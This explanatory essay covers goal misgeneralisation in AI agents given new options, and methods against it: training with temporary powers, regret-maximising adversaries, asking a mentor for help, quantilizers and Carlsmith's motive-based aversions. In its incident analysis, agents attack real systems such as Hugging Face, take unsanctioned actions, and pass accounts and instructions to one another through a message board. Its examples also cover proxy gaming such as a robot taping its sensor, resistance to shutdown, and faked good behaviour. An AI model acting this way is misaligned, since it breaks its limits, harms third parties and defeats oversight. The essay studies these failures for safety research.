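| Persistence that was harmless with fewer options | The GitHub submission | At Hugging Face, training had offered and rewarded similar options | Earlier versions tried to pass barriers just as often, but failed |
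| A reward that favoured the behaviour | The Hugging Face intrusion | Rewards alone don't explain the first attempts | Copies trained without such rewards behave better |
| A belief that the environment was simulated | Anthropic's research model | Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued | Training rewarded attacks on realistic simulated targets, and models stop when they learn that a target is real |
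| Unclear instructions | AISI's runs, in part | The Hugging Face agents knew their limits | Models obeyed explicit limits in training even when breaking them would have helped |

An incident would be a clear case of goal misgeneralisation caused by new options only if the agent had learned to persist under correct rewards. The agent might then have learned the goal of getting the task marked as complete, when the intended goal was to complete it within the rules. If training had already rewarded breaking the rules, the reward was at least partly at fault.

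The best way to distinguish these two explanations would be to train three copies of a model from the same starting point. The first would train on the original tasks with the original rewards, including those for out-of-bounds solutions. The second would train on the same tasks but earn nothing for such solutions. The third would train in an environment where such solutions were impossible. Researchers would then give all three the same unintended opening in a sealed test. If only the first copy used it, the faulty rewards would be the likely cause. If the third used it as well but the second did not, the third had behaved well in training because it lacked the option to do otherwise.

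This would take a lot of compute for a large model. A first step that needs less is to count attempts, including failed ones, in existing training records. Persistence would be the better-supported explanation if attempts were common from the beginning and only their success rate rose, while the reward explanation would be better supported if attempts became common only after some had earned a reward.

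The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Wijk and colleagues could not answer these questions in the Hugging Face case, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The published evidence on its origin in training therefore comes from OpenAI, which trained the models.

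### Why incidents do not give rates or causes

Claude attacked real systems in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Calculating how often Claude attacks a real system when it can would require the number of runs in which it came across one, which Anthropic's July account does not give. If there were six such runs, Claude attacked every time, and if there were 6,000, it attacked in 0.1% of them.

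AISI's figures come closer to a rate because it reports how often it ran the main models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. A difference as large as that between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are much weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than 17 separate decisions would be.

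The same problem affects the count of 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many joined after reading messages from others, so the count partly measures how fast an idea spread. Sol made up 5% of the attacking agents, but that share depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show that Sol was less inclined to attack than the research model. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on Sol to analyse the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

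Nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read came from agents that had used the message board. Those transcripts can show what the agents were trying to do, but not why thousands of others never joined them. To find out whether impossible tasks cause such attacks, we would also need to know how many agents given impossible tasks gave up or reported failure.

Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped. This could reflect a trend towards better behaviour, but it could also be due to the scenarios, since each model faced a different one and saw different evidence that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison. It has since agreed to an eight-week METR investigation with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These could include runs where the same models found an opening and did not use it.

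## Methods for keeping a goal intact as options grow

If an agent goes wrong because it lacked certain options in training, developers could let it practise with some of them while feedback is still available. In 2022, participants in a training programme for alignment researchers proposed occasionally giving an agent "superpowers". In a grid world where the agent should collect a coin, it might temporarily be able to move the coin, teleport, walk through walls or rewrite any square. An agent that used such a power to pursue a proxy goal would earn no reward, and training could correct it before the mistake mattered.

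For the cleaning robot, this would mean giving it an arm and tape in some training rounds. A robot with the sensor goal would tape over the sensor and get −1 from the inspector instead of the 7 it gets for vacuuming.

The proposal also encourages the agent to explore outcomes when it is unsure whether they earn reward. An agent that has only collected yellow coins might create a yellow line, find that it earns nothing, and then try a red coin. Powers can also let an agent skip intermediate steps that it might otherwise come to value for their own sake. In the keys-and-chests maze, an agent that could open chests without keys would have less reason to learn to pursue keys.

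Among other objections, commenters on the proposal argued that developers have to program the powers into a simulation anyway, so they could vary the simulation at random instead. The proposers largely agreed for agents that don't plan with a model of the world, but they expected an agent with powers to find difficult cases by itself. This could be an advantage, because a developer who varies the coin's position has already guessed that position matters.

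A more serious objection is that the agent may learn rules about the powers themselves. A robot that loses points for using tape may learn to leave its arm alone, and still aim for a zero reading when it gets another tool. The proposers hoped that training would favour one goal for all situations because that is simpler than separate rules, but "never use the arm" is simple too. Developers could make that rule less attractive by also lending the robot the dry mop, which earns 9 points. A robot that ignored its arm would lose 2 points whenever the mop was available.

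Powers can also make a task too easy. An agent that can always pull the coin towards itself never needs to learn to jump, so it can't reach the coin once the power is gone. Making powers available only some of the time should help, since the agent then has to learn ordinary skills as well.

The hardest objection to answer is that simulated powers may not resemble the powers an agent gains later. Good behaviour with a few easily programmed powers is weak evidence of how an agent far more capable than its designers would behave. The proposers also suggested a more ambitious version for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. In this version, the agent rewrites that model to show its ideal world and earns reward according to how good that world really is. This requires a reliable way to judge imagined worlds. One commenter also asked how anyone would find the part of a learned model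 that represents the coin.

The proposers planned an experiment but do not appear to have published results. Brown and Young's maze agents provide some indirect evidence about timing. Most of these agents trained on one coloured shape and then on another. After the second stage, they still valued features of their first goal, even those irrelevant to the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. If superpowers work similarly, developers should introduce them early, before the agent learns to value a proxy. This is an extrapolation, because the mazes contained no superpowers.

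### Training on the worst cases

Instead of waiting for an agent to encounter a revealing situation, developers can search for one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary, a program that selects environments in which the agent has high *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected reward in an environment and what the agent's policy achieves there:

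G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the environment, such as the layout of a maze, and V is the expected total reward.

A robot with the sensor goal has a regret of 0 in a room without an arm. In a room with an arm and tape, it could earn 7 but gets −1, so its regret is 8. If one training room in 1,000 has an arm, the wrong goal lowers the average score by only 0.008 points, so ordinary training may never correct that goal. The adversary would keep choosing rooms with an arm until the robot stopped using the tape.

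An adversary that maximises regret is more useful than one that minimises the agent's score. The second kind might choose mazes that no agent can solve. Good and bad agents both score zero in such mazes, so regret is zero and an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the environments considered. The theorem also covers new tools, such as an arm, if the presence or absence of the tool is treated as a feature of the environment. But the guarantee applies only to environments that the adversary can choose, so developers must be able to simulate the environment with the tool present, and they must give correct rewards there.

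In the experiments, one adversary stored mazes where the agent's regret had been high and reused them. A more advanced one also made small random changes to the stored mazes. When the cheese usually lay in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of mazes were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best combination used the more advanced adversary and calculated the highest possible score exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels that the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

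That exact calculation is possible only because a program can solve these mazes. A more widely applicable method estimates regret by comparing the agent's current score with its best score so far in the same maze. This worked badly in the keys-and-chests game. The revealing mazes had 3 chests instead of 10, so the agent rarely got a high score there by luck, and the regret estimate was too low. With this estimate, the more advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training.

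The experiment most relevant to option expansion started with no revealing mazes. An adversary that could only reuse mazes, or edit them without creating revealing ones, therefore could not find any. When its edits could create revealing mazes, the agents learned the intended goal. A similar search might add tools to a simulated room and find a dangerous one before anyone has thought of it, provided the simulation represents what that tool can do.

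A language model might also suggest what is missing from training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave records of an agent learning to find cheese near the corner of a maze to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, asked GPT-4 which runs were better, and trained a reward model on its answers. They finished training the agent in the original mazes, using the reward model.

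The method improved the agent's results on new mazes for seven sizes of the area where the cheese could be placed during training, and made no difference for three. Unsurprisingly, it did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, because the final training used mazes where going to the corner also meant going to the cheese. Similarly, a language model's good suggestion about a new tool would be of little use unless the agent could then train with the tool.

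### Asking for help

When developers can't reproduce a new option in training, they could teach the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask what to do. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on clear tables and now finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The robot can find out by asking someone, but not by reasoning more carefully about the same training.

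In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent that had learned to run right ask a second agent for advice at any step. The second agent had trained with coins in random places. Some versions of the first agent asked when it was uncertain which action to take, and others asked when a separate program judged that the screen or the agent's internal activity looked unusual.

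Every version did better than an agent that never asked, but none clearly beat asking at random moments, and those that relied on uncertainty about actions did worse. They mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. One took the screen as input, and asked on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal activity as input, and asked less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the program might have ignored information about coins that it didn't need. If they are right, the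 agent could not have recognised a coin in the wrong place as unusual.

In a later version that Plaut describes, the agent's first request hands control to the expert for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did better than handing randomly chosen levels to the expert. In one, the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a low probability, and in the other it asks with a fixed probability at every step. The second method works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so is more likely to ask eventually. Plaut points out that this is useful only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that has just made a forbidden payment may ask for help too late.

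An agent may also have to work with an expert it has never met. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for this case. The agent trains alone and must learn when to hand over control in environments that have changed.

Language models can act more cautiously when developers tell them to. In an experiment by Plaut, 12 models used tools to carry out 144 tasks. When their instructions said they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or lacked important information, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment did not include a comparison group given a general reminder to be safe, so the option to quit may not explain the improvement. Another limitation is that a language model assigned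 the scores.

Training can improve the questions that models ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for asking a person about gaps in their instructions that they could not resolve themselves. A model trained only on database tasks also became better at asking for help with software tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging for an agent that gets an unfamiliar tool, but these models lacked information about a task. A robot that aims for a zero reading and can predict what tape does lacks no information that it would treat as relevant, so it has no reason to ask.

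Plaut proposes making requests for help part of how an agent learns its goal, so that it stays uncertain about what people want. He doesn't propose this as a way to catch an agent that already has a wrong goal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith sees a danger in relying on that uncertainty. An agent that defers to people because it is unsure of their values has a reason to learn more about those values, perhaps by methods people would reject, such as scanning their brains. It may also stop deferring once it becomes confident that it knows them.

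### What an agent would need to know about the unfamiliar

Plaut and his co-authors have also proved theorems about asking for help. They begin with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. An agent that can learn only by trying things cannot reliably avoid the bad action, because the first mistake is permanent. The agent can solve the problem if it has a *mentor*, someone who can demonstrate the right action.

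The theorem assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Under these and some standard assumptions, there is an algorithm for which the number of questions the agent asks the mentor and the total reward it loses relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the time the agent has been running. The average number of questions and the average loss per step therefore both tend to zero, even though some mistakes would be impossible to undo.

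Another theorem covers agents that have no mentor but can decline to act, which earns 0. The reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose acting earns 7 in a familiar situation, and the reward can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. The agent can then act safely up to 3.5 units away. It explores situations close to the familiar one and declines to act in distant ones, where a mistake could do unlimited harm.

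Both theorems depend on a measure of distance that reflects what people care about. If the cleaning robot measured distance by sensor readings, it would treat a taped sensor as familiar and would neither ask for help nor decline to act. The CoinRun agent may have the same problem with coins. During training, an agent may have no reason to learn to notice the features that should make it careful.

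### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how far an agent can optimise for its goal, but doesn't change the goal. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as an estimate of what careful people would do in the agent's place. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that part in proportion to γ.

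An action a that made up a share γ(a) of the whole distribution can make up at most γ(a)/q of the part that remains. For any harm that we can express as a cost c(a) ≥ 0, the expected cost therefore satisfies

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c]

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. The designers don't need to identify or specify the harm. This is the method's main attraction, because nobody can list every harm a new option might cause.

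Suppose human cleaners who had tape would cover the sensor in one round out of 10,000. A robot with the sensor goal ranks this action first, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 covers the sensor in one round out of 100. With q = 0.1, it covers the sensor in one round out of 1,000, while a robot that maximises its goal covers it every round.

A smaller q can lead to worse outcomes even when the agent's goal is usually accurate. The table shows the results for the earlier agent that grossly overestimates 1% of its options, when it chooses from a very large number of equally likely options.

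| Fraction q | Share of choices that are gross errors | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a random choice) | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.62 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.72 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

Moderate selection finds good options without picking mainly errors. The best fraction of options to select depends on how common gross errors are, and the designers may not know this when the options are new.

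The KL penalty used in training language models also keeps a system close to a trusted one, but it gives weaker protection against rare actions than a quantilizer does. Raising an action's probability 10,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, can add as little as 0.08 to the KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to at most one in 10,000.

If an action is absent from the trusted distribution, γ(a) = 0 and the quantilizer never chooses it. This protects completely against new options but also rules out their benefits. If the cleaners in the example had neither tape nor a mop, the robot will never cover its sensor with its new arm, but it will never mop the floor either. For the robot to mop, the designers have to extend the distribution with examples of people using the new tools, which may include some misuse.

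The protection also fails if a familiar action gains a new effect. Suppose "cover the sensor" was always on the robot's list of commands, did nothing without an arm, and made up 2% of the trusted distribution. Once the robot has an arm, this command fills the top 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it every time. The inequality still holds, but the designers should no longer trust the distribution.

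Long tasks cause another problem. If the agent applies the method separately at each step, a harmful sequence of three actions can become (1/q)³ times as likely, which is a million times for q = 0.01. Ranking complete plans instead limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over complete plans, and there may be few human examples of plans that run for weeks.

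### Motives to reject certain actions

In a 2025 essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith argues that an AI doesn't have to share people's views about which outcomes are best, so long as it is strongly motivated to reject certain actions. He is mainly concerned with "rogue" behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself.

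One kind of motive applies to the action itself and not to its consequences. An AI that wanted to maximise how often it follows instructions might resist shutdown, because it can't follow instructions once it is off. An AI that only checks whether its next action follows its instructions would accept shutdown, even though it won't be able to follow any afterwards. It could still pursue a long-term result when instructed to, just as a person who cares about acting well may work hard to save children's lives.

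Carlsmith expects small errors to matter less in motives that rule out actions, such as an aversion to dishonesty, than in goals about outcomes. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may act strangely in some cases, but it doesn't follow that it will try to take over. He compares this with recognising pictures of cats. A system can sort most new pictures correctly with a concept of "cat" that differs from ours, but producing the most cat-like picture possible would probably require a more exact concept. An aversion to dishonesty is more like sorting, because it rules out some actions and the AI chooses among the rest based on its other motives.

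The cleaning robot could keep its sensor goal and still be safe if it also had an aversion to interfering with the sensor. Covering the sensor scores 9 and vacuuming scores 7, so the robot would choose vacuuming if the aversion subtracted more than 2 points from covering the sensor. The designers would not have to teach it to care about clean floors.

Choosing the strength of the aversion is difficult. If it subtracts 3 points, the robot will interfere once a new tool makes interference worth 11, because 11 − 3 = 8 is more than the 7 points it gets for vacuuming. If it subtracts 1,000 and vacuuming carries a 1% risk of bumping the sensor, the expected penalty is 10 points, so vacuuming is worth 7 − 10 = −3 and the robot prefers to wait. Carlsmith therefore expects absolute prohibitions to work badly and thinks developers will have to balance the weights. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests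 this problem is real, because many of the agents understood the rule but it had too little influence on what they did.

### Searching for a way around the aversion

Carlsmith also accepts that the nearest unblocked strategy is a central problem for his approach. An AI that won't lie might find a harmful plan that involves no lies. This could happen even if its concept of lying were exactly the human one, so making the AI more human-like would not solve the problem.

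The comparison with sorting pictures is less reassuring when the agent is searching for options that get past the aversion. Suppose the aversion rules out 99% of harmful options and its mistakes are independent. If the agent finds one harmful option that it prefers to every permitted one, the chance that the aversion fails to exclude it is 1%. With ten such options, the chance that the aversion misses at least one is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%. If it misses any, the agent takes one of them, however reliable the aversion is on a randomly chosen option. The aversion will often treat related options alike, which would make the figures for ten and 100 too high, but they show why an aversion that works now might fail after the agent gains more options.

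Carlsmith wants developers to restrict an AI's options as well as shape its motives. In his account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it wants power, how averse it is to the available routes to power, how much it fears failing, and how satisfied it is with the best permitted alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that an AI could take over so easily that even a slight preference for power would lead it to do so. If the AI has few routes and a real risk of failure, a moderate aversion to those routes might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with research on making more capable ones safe.

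He recommends something close to the training on ethical reasons and on advice to users that improved Claude's results in honeypot evaluations. However, those evaluations did not test whether the motives would withstand a long search for ways around them.

### Generalising without room for mistakes

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The only direct way to test whether an AI will reject a catastrophic option is to give it one, and if it accepts, there may be no chance to try again. Developers must therefore infer what it will do with dangerous options from what it does with safe ones, and they must do this again each time its options expand.

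He doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one, and engineers have got some complicated projects, such as the Moon landing, right on the first attempt. The AI also only has to behave safely with the dangerous options it will actually encounter.

The inference is harder to make about an AI for several reasons. Developers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour was good, or to produce good behaviour even when they can recognise it. They can't test how an AI would react to a technology that doesn't exist yet. The AI may be deliberately misleading them, and they understand little of how it reaches its decisions. A more capable AI can also do more with the same access, which makes it dangerous to test in a larger number of ordinary situations. For example, an AI that is very good at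 manipulating people might be unsafe even to talk to.

Carlsmith's plan has four steps. Developers first make the AI follow instructions wherever a failure would be harmless, and then make sure it isn't faking this good behaviour. Next they study how its behaviour changes across many safe situations, until they can predict what it will do in dangerous ones. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. He expects the instructions to be the easiest part. He identifies a wider choice of actions as one of the things that could expose a shallow motive during the third step, but leaves much of the science needed to solve this problem for later.

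This is easier to study in AI than in humans, because researchers can run the same model through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change in training. They could add harmless tools one by one and measure how well the model's behaviour with the first ten predicts its behaviour with the eleventh. If the predictions failed for harmless tools, researchers would have little reason to trust them for dangerous ones.

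Carlsmith also suggests making the step from safe to dangerous options smaller. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it again at its new level before giving it any. They could also keep reviewing a random sample of its real tasks and training it on the results. If the AI can't tell which tasks they will review, the unreviewed tasks become familiar to it too.

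Random review works best against harms that people can repair. If reviewers check one task in 100, an AI that occasionally does harm will on average have done so 100 times by the time they first see a case. That may be acceptable for small errors in a spreadsheet, but a single unreviewed task can cause harm that nobody can undo.
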